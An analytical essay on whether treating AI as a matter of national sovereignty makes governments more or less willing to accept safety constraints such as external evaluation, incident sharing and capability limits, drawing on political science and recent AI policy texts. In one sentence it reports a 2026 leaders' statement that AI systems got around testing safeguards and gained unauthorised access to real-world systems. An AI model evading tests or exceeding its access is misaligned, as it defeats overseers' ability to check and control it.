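# Does treating AI as a matter of national sovereignty make states more or less willing to accept safety constraints?

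## What sovereignty means for AI, and what states are being asked to accept

Sovereignty is a state's authority to govern itself and its territory without taking orders from outside. Governments have long invoked it over borders, laws and armies. Some extended it to the internet from about 2010, and many extended it to artificial intelligence (AI) after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) describes "sovereign AI" as an offshoot of digital sovereignty, the idea that governments should control how digital technology develops because so much else in a country depends on it. Governments now fund national computing centres and language models under the name "sovereign AI".

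Governments have also begun to press for safety constraints on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. In September 2026, leaders and foreign ministers from twenty countries and the President of the European Commission signed a joint statement, published in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory tests before release, independent evaluation, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could verify compliance. A government that treats AI as a sovereign matter might object to at least some of these measures, but whether it has grounds to do so depends a good deal on what it means by sovereignty.

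### Four senses of the word

The political scientist Stephen Krasner separated four meanings of sovereignty that people tend to confuse. *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) uses "international legal sovereignty" for states' recognition of one another as independent entities that can make agreements. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so a treaty on AI would probably go ahead without its signature, even though it dominates the manufacture of the advanced chips on which frontier models run.

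Westphalian sovereignty, which Krasner by 2001 preferred to call "Vattelian", is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's territory. The United Arab Emirates gave some of it up in 2024, when its state-aligned AI company G42 partnered with Microsoft. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, describes the arrangement. The Emirates keep ownership of the physical infrastructure through G42, while Microsoft has operational control and makes many of the decisions on compliance and security, under an intergovernmental assurance agreement. Krasner gives a rather similar example, the bondholders' committees that regulated finance in some Balkan states in the nineteenth century.

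Domestic sovereignty concerns the authorities inside a state and how effectively they regulate what happens there. China requires providers of generative AI to register, filter content and follow auditing protocols, and its domestic sovereignty over AI depends on how well its regulators can enforce those rules. A government that cannot get a local company to hand over its test results has a domestic sovereignty problem, even if no other state has ever interfered with it.

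Interdependence sovereignty is a state's ability to control what crosses its border. The United States bans the export of certain advanced chips to China, but Chinese engineers used gaps in the 2024 rules to reach such chips through cloud computing. Washington kept its legal authority over exports but lacked control over cross-border access to the chips.

Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together", and a state can use one kind of sovereignty to give up some of another. The members of the European Union used their international legal sovereignty, the power to make treaties, to create a court with authority over them, which reduced their Westphalian sovereignty. A state that signed a treaty admitting foreign AI inspectors would be doing the same. Its government and opposition could therefore both be right if one called the signature a sovereign act and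 the other called the inspectors a loss of sovereignty.

Krasner also distinguishes the ways states come to give up autonomy. In a convention, a government accepts outside scrutiny whatever others do. In a contract, it accepts limits on condition that the other parties keep their side. Under coercion or imposition, a stronger state leaves a weaker one worse off. Opening a national laboratory to inspectors unconditionally would be a convention, and halting the training of larger models for as long as rivals also halt would be a contract. An export ban on chips may slow a country's AI development as much as any treaty would, but the country hasn't agreed to it, so the ban isn't evidence of its willingness to accept constraints.

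### What governments mean by AI sovereignty

Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's ability to make its own decisions about critical AI infrastructure and its use. They explicitly exclude complete self-sufficiency. The definition is broad because the practice is broad, and it covers at least three claims.

In one sense, sovereignty is a right to be left alone. China's government set out a policy of "cyber sovereignty" in a 2010 white paper and used it to extend state control over information and shut out foreign competitors such as Google and Facebook. The United States has lately adopted its own version. In its recent National Security Strategy, the Trump administration denounced international institutions for seeking "to dissolve individual state sovereignty", and in early 2026 the president ordered the government out of 66 international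 organisations. The administration was criticising institutions in general, but it would presumably also be suspicious of a new international body for AI.

Sovereignty can also mean a right to regulate. Tanner and colleagues describe a European version that covers choice and agency for society as a whole as well as the powers of the state. The EU's AI Act makes access to the European market conditional on safety requirements and obligations based on fundamental rights, for foreign and European companies alike. A government that claims this right does not object to testing in principle, but it wants to write the rules for it.

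The most expensive claim is to the ability to build AI, or at least to secure access to it. Singapore spent about $52 million on SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. South Korea selected five teams to build national foundation models, and the United Kingdom has backed a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million. Chavez found that the motives for such projects include protecting a language, attracting investment and guarding against a foreign supplier raising its prices or cutting off service. He also observed that it is sometimes unclear what governments mean by sovereignty in this context.

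Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, break this ability into four pillars: data (D), computing infrastructure (C), control over models (M), and norms (N), by which they mean building local languages, values and cultural priorities into the system. They score a country between 0 and 1 on each pillar and take a weighted sum,

$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N,$$

where the weights add up to 1 and reflect what the government cares about. Sovereignty on this account is a matter of degree. The pillars also interact, in that control over models depends partly on the product of D and C, so a country with excellent data and no chips gets little from the data. Singh and Sengupta warn against confusing data localization with data sovereignty as well. A law can keep records on servers inside the country while a foreign company manages them.

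None of the pillars measures whether a country's models are safe or who may test them. The closest is the norms pillar, which is about culture. A country could score very highly on the index whether it allowed foreign evaluators into all of its laboratories or none of them.

The three claims are easily confused because governments make more than one of them, often in the same document. China asserts a right to exclude outsiders, regulates its companies closely and invests in every part of the supply chain. A minister who calls for "sovereign AI" may be asking for a budget, defending a law or warning off an inspector, and listeners can choose the meaning they prefer. The claims also differ in how achievable they are. Any recognised state can assert a right to exclude outsiders, whatever its technical capacity. But Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can control the whole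 supply chain, from minerals and energy through chips to models, because a few firms and jurisdictions hold the critical points.

### The three constraints and who bears them

External evaluation means testing of a model or developer by someone the developer does not control. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a public body that the government set up after hosting the 2023 AI Safety Summit, does this work. The institute is an external evaluator for a British company, and for an American company it is also a foreign one. In either case, the company has to open its systems and explain them. When the evaluator is foreign, the company's home government also gives something up, because another state learns about technology that the home government may regard as strategic. A country that only imports AI gives up almost nothing, because it gets the results of tests on foreign companies'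 systems.

Information sharing means passing incident reports, test results or warnings to other governments or to an international body. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call referred to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. If a government learned that a model from one of its own companies had done this, telling its neighbours would be information sharing. This constrains the state more directly than evaluation does, because the government itself decides whether to pass the report on, and the report may reveal weaknesses in the state's networks or the interests of its intelligence services. The company would be embarrassed and might lose customers abroad.

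A capability limit is a rule that stops or delays the building or release of AI above an agreed threshold. For example, a treaty could bar developers from releasing a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided until evaluators have cleared its safeguards. The President of the Republic of Finland's text does not go that far. It proposes exploring an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", which would require states to meet but leaves open what they would do at the meeting. A capability limit would first burden the companies building the most advanced AI and the states where they are based, chiefly the United States and China. Other states would give up the option of building AI above the threshold, which most of them could not do soon anyway, and perhaps some access to new products.

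So the same sentence in a declaration can place very different demands on different governments. Neither the United States nor China is among the twenty countries in the September call, and for most of those twenty, mandatory testing of frontier models would fall mainly on other countries' companies. These governments may be sincere, but signing required little of them, so their signatures are weak evidence of how they would respond to a demanding request.

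### Sovereignty cost

Comparing such requests requires a measure of what a state gives up, usually called "sovereignty cost". The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal popularized the term in a 2000 article on why states sometimes choose binding rules with outside enforcement (hard law) and sometimes looser arrangements (soft law). They rank these costs from "simple differences in outcome on particular issues", through the loss of authority over decisions in a whole area, to more fundamental encroachments on sovereignty.

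The legal scholar Oona Hathaway rejects the lower end of that scale in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (2008). She points out that if any difference in outcome counts, every international rule that has any effect imposes a sovereignty cost, and the term no longer distinguishes between such rules. She prefers to define the cost more narrowly, as a reduction in the state's autonomy. Under that definition, sovereignty costs arise mainly when states delegate the authority to decide or act to an international body, and an agreement without delegation has little or no sovereignty cost.

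The narrow meaning is slightly too narrow for AI, because a capability limit with no inspectors delegates nothing but still removes a choice the government used to have. Sovereignty cost is therefore best defined as the authority or freedom of action a state loses by accepting a constraint, apart from any economic or military loss. Suppose a government agrees to let a foreign institute test its leading company's model for a month before release. The month of lost sales is an economic loss. If the testers discover something useful to a foreign army, that is a military loss. The sovereignty cost is that a foreign body now has a role in a decision that used to belong to the country alone. That cost is small if the institute can only publish its findings and large if it can block the release.

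Officials have little reason to distinguish these losses in public, and a government worried about sales may well say it is worried about sovereignty. Hathaway adds that a state's consent considerably reduces the conflict, because by delegating, a state often uses its authority to get something it could not get alone. A cost in her sense must be weighed against what the state gains, and is not in itself a reason to refuse.

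### The word, the programme and the interest

It is easy to confuse whether a government talks about sovereignty, whether it is paying for a sovereign AI programme, and whether it has something to gain by refusing a constraint. Canada does the first two, having named sovereignty as a primary driver of a computing strategy worth about $1.5 billion. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, nevertheless signed the September call, and in November the government's website published a further international text on AI safety, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Conversely, a government can turn evaluators away on grounds of trade secrecy or national security without ever mentioning sovereignty.

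The model in Singh and Sengupta's paper gives a neat picture of the difference between a programme and a preference. They suppose that a government chooses its spending on the four pillars and also a level of openness O, from 0 (isolation) to 1 (full participation in international networks), so as to maximise

$$W = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\, g \ln(1+kO) - \lambda p O.$$

Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, g and k set the benefits of openness, p is the exposure to foreign dependence that each unit of openness brings, and λ is how much the government minds that exposure. Setting the marginal benefit of openness equal to its marginal cost gives

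$$O^* = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,g}{\lambda p} - \frac{1}{k}$$

whenever the result lies between 0 and 1. Spending on the pillars does not appear in it. In the model, a government can double its budget for chips and data centres and stay exactly as open as before. It closes up if it starts to put more weight on sovereignty (a higher α) or becomes more afraid of exposure (a higher λ), and also if openness comes to bring smaller benefits (a lower g or k) or more exposure (a higher p).

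This follows from Singh and Sengupta's choice to treat sovereignty and openness as separate terms in the function, which they did not estimate from states' behaviour. Their definition of openness also includes joint research, open models and cross-border cloud services, but not inspection. Still, the model shows why a large national AI budget alone is poor evidence that a state is unwilling to let outsiders in.

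### What counts as acceptance

Governments can agree to constraints that barely bind them. *The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, offers three scales for assessing a commitment: obligation (whether the rule legally binds the state), precision (how exactly it specifies the conduct) and delegation (whether a third party has authority to interpret or apply it). A commitment can be high on one scale and low on another. The scales suggest a way to rank AI safety commitments from weaker to stronger.

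| Step | What the government does | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Endorses a declaration | Nobody with authority to do so |
| National law | Makes companies test their models or report incidents | Its own regulators |
| Binding agreement | Owes other states reports, access or restraint | The other parties, from whatever they receive |
| Admission | Lets a foreign or international evaluator examine models | The evaluator, directly |

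The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) belongs on the lowest step. In this declaration of 9 November, policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and stated that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The declaration supports cooperation more strongly than most texts do, but it only commits them to establishing a framework, and nearly everything about that framework still has to be settled. The EU's AI Act is one step up. It is legally binding on companies, but the Union gives up no autonomy to outsiders because it wrote the rules and can amend them. Its member states are in a different position because they share that power with one another.

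The steps do not always come in order. A company may invite a foreign institute to test its model with no treaty or law in place, and the government then accepts external evaluation by not forbidding it. A government may also be high on the ladder for one constraint and low for another, for example by admitting evaluators while refusing any limit on capability. The upper steps are better evidence of willingness, because a government that takes them gives up something it will notice. Krasner calls the gap between the norms that states endorse and the way they act "organized hypocrisy", and he considers it a permanent feature of international politics.

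Tanner and colleagues say governments have yet to settle how to reconcile AI sovereignty with cooperation on safety. Part of the answer depends on whether presenting AI as a matter of sovereignty makes a government more or less willing to accept stricter safety constraints. It may become less willing, because the framing turns a technical request into a challenge to the state's authority. It may become more willing, because a government that feels in control of its AI can accept limits on itself and may want the means to check on others. Or the framing may make little difference, because governments accept the constraints that suit their interests and choose their words to match.

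## The case that sovereignty framing makes states less willing

On this view, calling AI a matter of sovereignty changes what officials ask about a safety constraint. When outsiders propose to test a frontier model, officials might otherwise consider whether the tests would catch anything dangerous and how long they would take. Once AI is a sovereign matter, they ask who has the right to decide, and they will seldom answer that a foreign institute does. The claim is fairly demanding, because it implies that if two governments had the same companies, rivals and fears, and only one described AI in terms of sovereignty, that one would be more likely to refuse a safety constraint. This might happen in four ways, any of which could hold even if the others failed.

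### The inspector as an intruder

The argument starts from non-interference, which is sovereignty in Krasner's Westphalian sense. If frontier AI is an internal affair, a foreign inspector in a data centre is exercising authority that foreigners have no right to. Making the inspection shorter, cheaper and more accurate will not bring a government that objects on these grounds any closer to agreeing. A worry about trade secrets is easier to deal with, because negotiators can write rules on what the inspector may see.

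People who favour international coordination also acknowledge that it constrains national sovereignty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, lists this among the drawbacks of coordination, along with less room for regulatory experiments and long negotiations between countries with different priorities.

Populist governments are probably more reluctant than others to give up authority. *The COVID-19 Pandemic, International Cooperation, and Populism* (2020), an essay in the journal *International Organization*, argues that populists, who divide society into a pure people and a corrupt elite, see handing authority to an international body as illegitimate in itself because its officials do not belong to the people. The essay cites Boris Johnson's complaint that the EU "subverts our democracy", which is an objection to where decisions are made, whatever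 their content. It also argues that populists discount information from international institutions even when it favours their own country. If that is right, information sharing would suffer too, since a populist government would give little weight to an international body's warning about an AI model. But the essay mostly deduces these reactions from a definition of populism, and plenty of governments that talk about AI sovereignty are not populist.

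The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, describes a similar reflex in Washington. Leicht sees no way that the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy, partly because refusing is "too easy a domestic political win". American safety advocates now often have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European ideas. Where the rules come from may matter more than what they contain, as Leicht doubts that the EU's transparency requirements for frontier developers add much to those in SB 53, a law that California passed for itself. Russian diplomats have also invoked sovereignty in United Nations debates on AI.

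The best reply is that negotiators can design an agreement that requires states to give up less sovereignty. A state can invite inspectors, restrict what they see and keep the right to send them home. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how such agreements might end, argues that governments will revise their assessment of AI faster than their assessments in other policy areas, so they will probably prefer agreements with a plausible exit. A signatory is also more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little sovereignty. However, an easy exit gives each party less reason to rely on the others. The essay on populism adds that populist leaders still cooperate, mostly in bilateral deals that leave them more control. Non-interference may therefore be a much bigger obstacle to a global inspectorate than to an arrangement between two countries' institutes.

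### Promises of control

A leader who promises national control over AI gives opponents a standard to judge by. If the leader later lets a foreign institute examine a national laboratory, opponents can attack the decision by quoting the promise, without needing to understand the tests. A leader who foresees this may refuse the inspection even if privately convinced it would be useful.

The closest experimental evidence concerns membership of international organisations. *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reports four survey experiments run in the United States during the first Trump administration. In one, respondents read about an economic organisation in which American efforts to improve the country's trade position had fallen short. Some also read that analysts argued the organisation had reduced national security, worsened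 the effects of globalisation or cost too much. Support for leaving was 12% among those given no such argument and 25% among those given one, and the three arguments worked about equally well. Another experiment attributed the case for leaving to a fictional presidential candidate and produced similar results.

One sentence about the national interest can double support for leaving an organisation, although three quarters of those who read it still did not favour leaving. The political effect depends on party. When respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical candidates, Republicans were 5% more supportive of a candidate who would withdraw from an imperfect organisation, Democrats were 6–10% less supportive, and independents 4–5% less. A Republican president who had promised control would probably lose some support by conceding it, while a Democratic one might gain. The experiments tested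 a national interest frame, which is broader than sovereignty, and measured support for leaving an organisation rather than for staying out of one. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think voters are reluctant to give up a membership they already have. If so, voters should accept staying out of a new AI body more readily than leaving an old one, and the experiments may understate the framing's effect.

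However, voters may care more about results than about who decides. The essay on populism reports a survey experiment in five European countries in which respondents would accept a European court overruling their own courts if they agreed with the outcome. By the same logic, a leader who could show that foreign testers had caught a dangerous flaw would have little to fear from voters. Results are harder to show for AI inspections than for court rulings, because a court case has a visible winner, while most successful inspections would end with nothing happening.

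It is also unclear whether leaders follow public opinion on such questions or shape it. *The COVID-19 Pandemic, International Cooperation, and Populism* reports that Americans of both parties broadly supported the World Health Organization before the pandemic, and that its popularity fell after the Trump administration turned against it. Leaders who say voters would never accept foreign inspectors may have done much to create that opposition.

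### Public money in national champions

Sovereign AI programmes often support a "national champion", a company that the government singles out for money or favourable treatment. Once a government has paid for the company's chips or bought its shares, any delay to the next model costs the treasury money and embarrasses the minister who announced the investment, yet the same government decides whether to require that delay. In Singh and Sengupta's model, spending on national AI has no effect on how open a government chooses to be. People who worry about champions would say the model omits the main danger, that the spending changes what the government wants.

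In The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that a government with a stake in an AI laboratory has a conflict of interest and may hesitate to intervene against it, on safety or anything else. The Trump administration was reportedly discussing stakes in OpenAI and other leading developers, and China's national AI fund, which started with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion), was reportedly close to investing in DeepSeek.

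France offers an example from before most of today's sovereign AI programmes. In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiating the EU's AI Act, the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of foundation models (large models that others build on) should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had pressed for lighter rules. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, traces some of the links between Mistral and the French state. As a minister, Cédric O had called for more regulation, even if that made Europe's rules differ from America's. He later sat with Mistral's chief executive on a government advisory committee on generative AI, and French senators criticised him for a conflict of interest. But the three governments had to win over member states that had no leading AI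 company of their own to protect. They didn't get their way, and the final Act put binding obligations on general-purpose models.

Firmer evidence, though from a different field, shows what happens when a government regulates something it owns. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, compared public and private facilities under two American environmental laws. Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than similar private ones to be out of compliance with the Clean Air Act, and 20% more likely to have committed high-priority violations. Among violators, public facilities were 20% less likely to be fined. Public water utilities were 29% more likely than private ones to break the Safe Drinking Water Act's monitoring rules, which is perhaps the closest parallel to an AI laboratory skipping its safety tests.

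The comparison between public agencies and partly state-owned AI companies is imperfect. Teodoro and Konisky attribute the gap partly to public agencies having no profit motive and seldom facing elimination, so fines deter them less. An AI company in which the state holds 10% still has competitors and other shareholders. Their other explanation, that a regulator fining a public body penalises the same public it serves, applies better, because a government that fined a national champion it partly owned would bear part of the fine itself.

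Ownership can also give a government more influence over a company. Zhang argues that China is investing in DeepSeek partly to align its models with domestic chips, and a state that can influence which chips a developer uses could presumably also insist on safety tests. But Zhang's examples all concern industrial strategy, and none shows a government using its shares to slow a company down. A harder problem for the position is that this mechanism depends on money. A government with a billion dollars in a laboratory might hesitate to delay it even if it never used the word "sovereignty". The framing matters only if it led the government to spend money it would not otherwise have spent, or made the spending harder to question.

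### Dependence before catastrophe

A government can attend to only a few AI problems at once, and treating AI as a matter of sovereignty makes dependence on foreign suppliers one of the most urgent. A minister who fears that an American company could cut off the software in the country's hospitals will ask for guaranteed supply, local data centres and a domestic alternative. None of these measures would prevent someone from using a model to help make a pathogen. The minister will consider shared safety rules less urgent, and if Washington proposes them, may see them as further dependence on the United States.

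*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, gives the fullest account of this pattern. It draws on research by the programme and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and on a workshop the two held on 17 June 2026. According to the memo, most countries want "AI agency", the ability to make choices that fit their national interests, rather than self-sufficiency. In practice they seek guaranteed access to foreign models and hardware, some domestic capacity in case that access fails, and leverage to deter a cut-off, such as critical minerals, cheap energy, a large market or valuable local data. A country may be able to use such leverage only once before its suppliers go elsewhere.

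According to the memo, debates about sovereignty in many middle powers and emerging economies focus on dependency, foreign extraction of local resources, concentrated markets and subordination to stronger states. Cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents "have not been central to these debates to date", because people often see them as remote or less pressing than access to AI. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in June, the episode drew some attention to dangerous capabilities, but people abroad were mainly alarmed that Washington held a "kill switch".

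The memo considers a bargain in which the United States guarantees access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. Many countries do not trust American assurances, and those with nothing that Washington particularly wants have little leverage. Commitments framed around catastrophe "do not resonate strongly in many parts of the world", where economic development comes first and the more visible risks are lost jobs in the informal economy and cheaper labour in global supply chains. The participants also doubted that the US government could carry out this strategy. Middle powers might instead pool their purchasing power behind a "third stack", built on open models and independent of the United States and China, but they would struggle to organise it and Washington might try to stop them. Many national projects already lack clear funding and technical expertise.

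The workshop memo records expert judgement. Its participants came from civil society, industry and academia, so it describes governments' priorities as outsiders understand them, without a count of speeches or a survey of officials. The memo is also partly advice on how the United States should spread its AI abroad, which draws attention to foreign customers' complaints. The participants are unlikely to have missed a pattern this broad, but they are less well placed to explain it, and the memo lists how risk perceptions influence sovereignty strategies among its open questions.

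Michael Froman, a former US trade representative who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that leaders at the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi concentrated on access and foreign dependence rather than existential risk. Those priorities may have a simpler explanation than framing. According to Froman, the United States hosts roughly 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, so governments almost everywhere else have good reason to worry about dependence, whether or not they frame it as a matter of sovereignty.

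The memo itself contains the best objection. If powerful models spread and cause serious harm across borders, for instance by disabling critical infrastructure, governments may reconsider, and their national interests may come closer to what global safety requires. This may have started already. The September call for control of frontier AI came three months after the workshop, although most of the twenty countries gave up little by signing it. A government that gives catastrophe little thought also has no special reason to refuse a safety commitment if it comes with guaranteed access.

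Leicht is more pessimistic about asking middle powers to serve a global mission, because their governments have no resources to spare for one. They might well fund defences against AI misuse if advocates presented these as a national interest. Such defences would make a country safer, but would not require its government to accept outside evaluation, information sharing or a capability limit.

### How refusal spreads between states

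All four mechanisms work inside a single government. Two critics of AI sovereignty describe what happens when several governments turn inward together.

In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Lawfare, 2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier distinguishes "weak" sovereignty, where trusted allies control part of a country's AI supply chain, from "strong" sovereignty, where every part is domestic. Many countries had accepted the weak kind. Then the United States became a less reliable supplier, starting with a Biden administration rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to chips. Frazier expects governments that pursue strong sovereignty to channel AI development through institutions with security clearances and close ties to defence. Research once shared across borders would move into national laboratories. As more states became defensive, cooperation would decline, leading to the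 hostile competition each had feared, which Frazier calls a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

Frazier mainly wants to keep AI development open and useful to the public, especially in health, climate and education. One proposal is for each country to set up a public-interest endowment, funded partly by a fixed share of its military AI budget. Another is for countries to share technology in tiers, with regular inspections and rewards such as preferential access to advanced chips. Frazier considers the endowments more feasible because they would not require governments to surrender any meaningful sovereignty. The sharing agreements are the only proposal that includes inspections, and Frazier identifies the loss of domestic control as their biggest challenge.

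*AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker* argues against AI sovereignty on commercial grounds. Hodan Omaar wrote it in September 2025 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours open markets in technology. It distinguishes self-sufficiency from control over the terms on which foreign AI operates in a country, but calls both protectionism. Britain, for example, works with American suppliers but plans to favour computing infrastructure on British soil, even where a foreign service is equally secure and capable. American protectionism makes this worse, since some British businesses cite it as a reason to build sovereign AI. Omaar wants the United States and its partners to trade freely and lead together against China.

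This supports the position less than it appears to. Omaar writes about trade and does not discuss safety constraints. A government that demands safety tests before it admits a foreign model is also setting terms for foreign AI, and someone who shared Omaar's priorities might regard the tests as another trade barrier. Support for open markets therefore doesn't necessarily mean support for outside evaluation. Frazier's spiral is more directly relevant, but it is a forecast, and Frazier does not compare countries to see whether those with stronger sovereignty policies cooperate less on safety.

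### What would count against the position

The position would be hard to defend if governments that talk about AI sovereignty admitted foreign evaluators as readily as governments in similar circumstances that don't. Differences between China and Luxembourg, for example, would mostly reflect their size and rivalries. The evidence against the position would be stronger if a government began using the language of sovereignty while its companies and rivals stayed much the same, and it still shared incident reports and admitted testers as before.

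Evidence could also count against particular mechanisms. If officials resisted domestic evaluators as strongly as foreign ones, they would probably be worried about delay or secrecy, and non-interference would explain little. If a leader won an election on national control, then signed an inspection agreement and lost no support, that would cast doubt on the claim that such agreements lose leaders support. The argument about national champions would be weaker if a government blocked a model made by a company it partly owns because the model failed a safety test, and did so as quickly as it would for a private rival.

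A serious cross-border incident would be the hardest test of the claim about dependence. Governments preoccupied with foreign control might ask for shared warnings and common tests, which would count against the claim, or they might invest in domestic models and keep what they learned to themselves. The reaction to the Fable block looks more like the second response. But in that case a government had withdrawn a model, and governments might react quite differently to a model that had shut down their power grids.

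## The case that sovereignty framing makes states more willing

In 1923, an international court rejected the assumption behind the case for refusal, that a state becomes less sovereign when it accepts a constraint. Two years earlier, German authorities had refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal with contraband for a country at war. The Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to keep the canal open to ships of every nation at peace with it. Germany argued that its neutrality in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia was an essential part of its sovereignty, which it could not have given up in advance.

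The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ordered Germany to pay damages. The judges agreed that a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, but they declined to call this an abandonment of sovereignty, since "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". A government that signed a treaty admitting foreign AI evaluators could cite the judgment to argue that signing was a sovereign act.

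The judgment is weaker evidence of what makes governments willing to sign. Germany had already signed, after losing a war, and the judges only had to decide whether it could escape its obligation. They also accepted that doubt about a treaty's meaning is a reason to read limits on sovereignty narrowly, though never against the plain words. A vague clause on AI inspections might therefore protect the host more than the inspectors. *Who Killed Sovereignty* (Perez, 1996) quotes Hans Blix, a lawyer who later directed the International Atomic Energy Agency, as calling treaty obligations an expression of sovereignty but conceding that they "nibble at the sovereignty" of the state.

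In *The New Sovereignty*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1995) redefined sovereignty as "membership in reasonably good standing" in the regimes through which states manage their common affairs. A regime is a treaty together with the organisations and routines around it. They argue that when governments break treaties, it is usually because they lack the means to comply, find the rules unclear or have other priorities, and seldom out of defiance. They also argue that sanctions are rare and expensive, and that most states comply because they need to justify themselves to the other members. If a regime for AI safety existed, a government that stopped reporting incidents would lose standing in it and, on this definition, some of its sovereignty.

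Perez doubts that good standing can settle conflicts over fundamental values. Some supporters of the international whaling moratorium wanted to preserve stocks for future hunting, while others thought commercial whaling immoral. When the stakes are high enough, governments threaten to leave. A capability limit could divide its supporters in the same way, between those waiting for better safety research and those who never want AI above the threshold. AI also has no established regime in which a state could be in good standing. An American administration that ordered its government out of 66 international organisations evidently did not think its sovereignty depended on membership.

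Both arguments remove an objection to safety constraints but don't give a government a reason to want them. To make states more willing, the sovereignty framing has to supply that reason. The reason could come from a government's claim to regulate, its ability to judge for itself, its fear of domination, or the wording of the agreement.

### Rules for other countries' companies

A government that claims the right to regulate AI can make safety tests and incident reports a condition of sale, as the EU does through its AI Act, and defend these rules as self-government.

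Such rules can have effects well beyond the border. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes Iradukunda's 2025 argument about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, not to each product that uses it. A signatory could follow the code only in Europe, but it would then have to customise its models for each market. If that costs more than following the code everywhere, the code becomes the signatories' global baseline. Europe would then have constrained frontier models worldwide without negotiating a treaty.

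As with the September call, however, the burden falls mainly on other countries' companies. A government can be eager to test American models and still refuse to let Americans test its own. It has some reason to reciprocate for the sake of consistency, but Krasner's idea of "organized hypocrisy" suggests that governments tolerate a lot of inconsistency. The pressure to reciprocate would be stronger between two countries that both build models and want to sell them to each other, because each could keep out the other's untested models.

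One government's claim to sovereignty may also provoke another's. A European request for an American company's test results could trigger the reflex that Leicht attributes to Washington. Sovereignty framing would then have made Europe more willing to impose a constraint and the United States less willing to allow it.

Pooling authority comes closer to real acceptance of safety constraints. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends sharing sovereignty with other countries as one of four ways for middle powers to gain control over AI. Few of them have a market large enough to dictate terms to a frontier developer. If ten set up a joint evaluator, they could ask for more, but each would also have to accept its verdicts on their own companies. A government preoccupied with sovereignty might well give up some authority at home to gain some over foreign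 firms.

### Judging for oneself

A government without technical experts has to take safety rules on trust. If the US government announces that a model is too dangerous to release, a minister abroad cannot tell whether the danger is real or whether it is protecting its lead. The minister's government could repeat the tests if it had its own evaluators and computing power. Sovereign AI programmes pay for both, so they may make safety constraints easier to accept.

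In August 2026 the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, published Belli and Bhinder's *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, which treats AI safety as a strategic sovereignty issue. It lists twelve "enablers" of AI sovereignty, from data and energy to finance, and groups four of them under safety and security. They argue that for most states, replicating frontier AI is neither feasible nor required, but that a state needs to be able to "choose, adapt, inspect, and govern" the models it depends on. If it builds public services on a closed foreign model, the supplier can change the safety filters or withdraw the model at any moment. On this account, a sovereign state inspects models to protect itself, and a state that cannot do so has lost control of something important.

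Belli and Bhinder's recommendations mainly concern external evaluation and information sharing. They suggest that member states consider sharing environments for testing AI, recognising one another's rules, exchanging threat intelligence with trusted partners and responding jointly to incidents. A small country could contribute a few specialists to a shared testing centre and see the results firsthand, which it could not do if it only received a certificate from abroad.

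The same reasoning could apply between rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop AI advancing towards superintelligence. The agreement would support both countries' independent efforts to verify compliance, so each would have evidence from its own experts and would not have to take an international agency's word for it.

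The Digital Cooperation Organization's report is weak evidence of what governments think, because a disclaimer states that it does not represent the final position of the organisation or its members. Belli and Bhinder also want cooperation to preserve "national operational autonomy", and a shared testing centre that cannot delay a release would show little about whether states are willing to accept constraints. A government with a respected institute of its own can also use it as an excuse to tell foreign evaluators that they are not needed.

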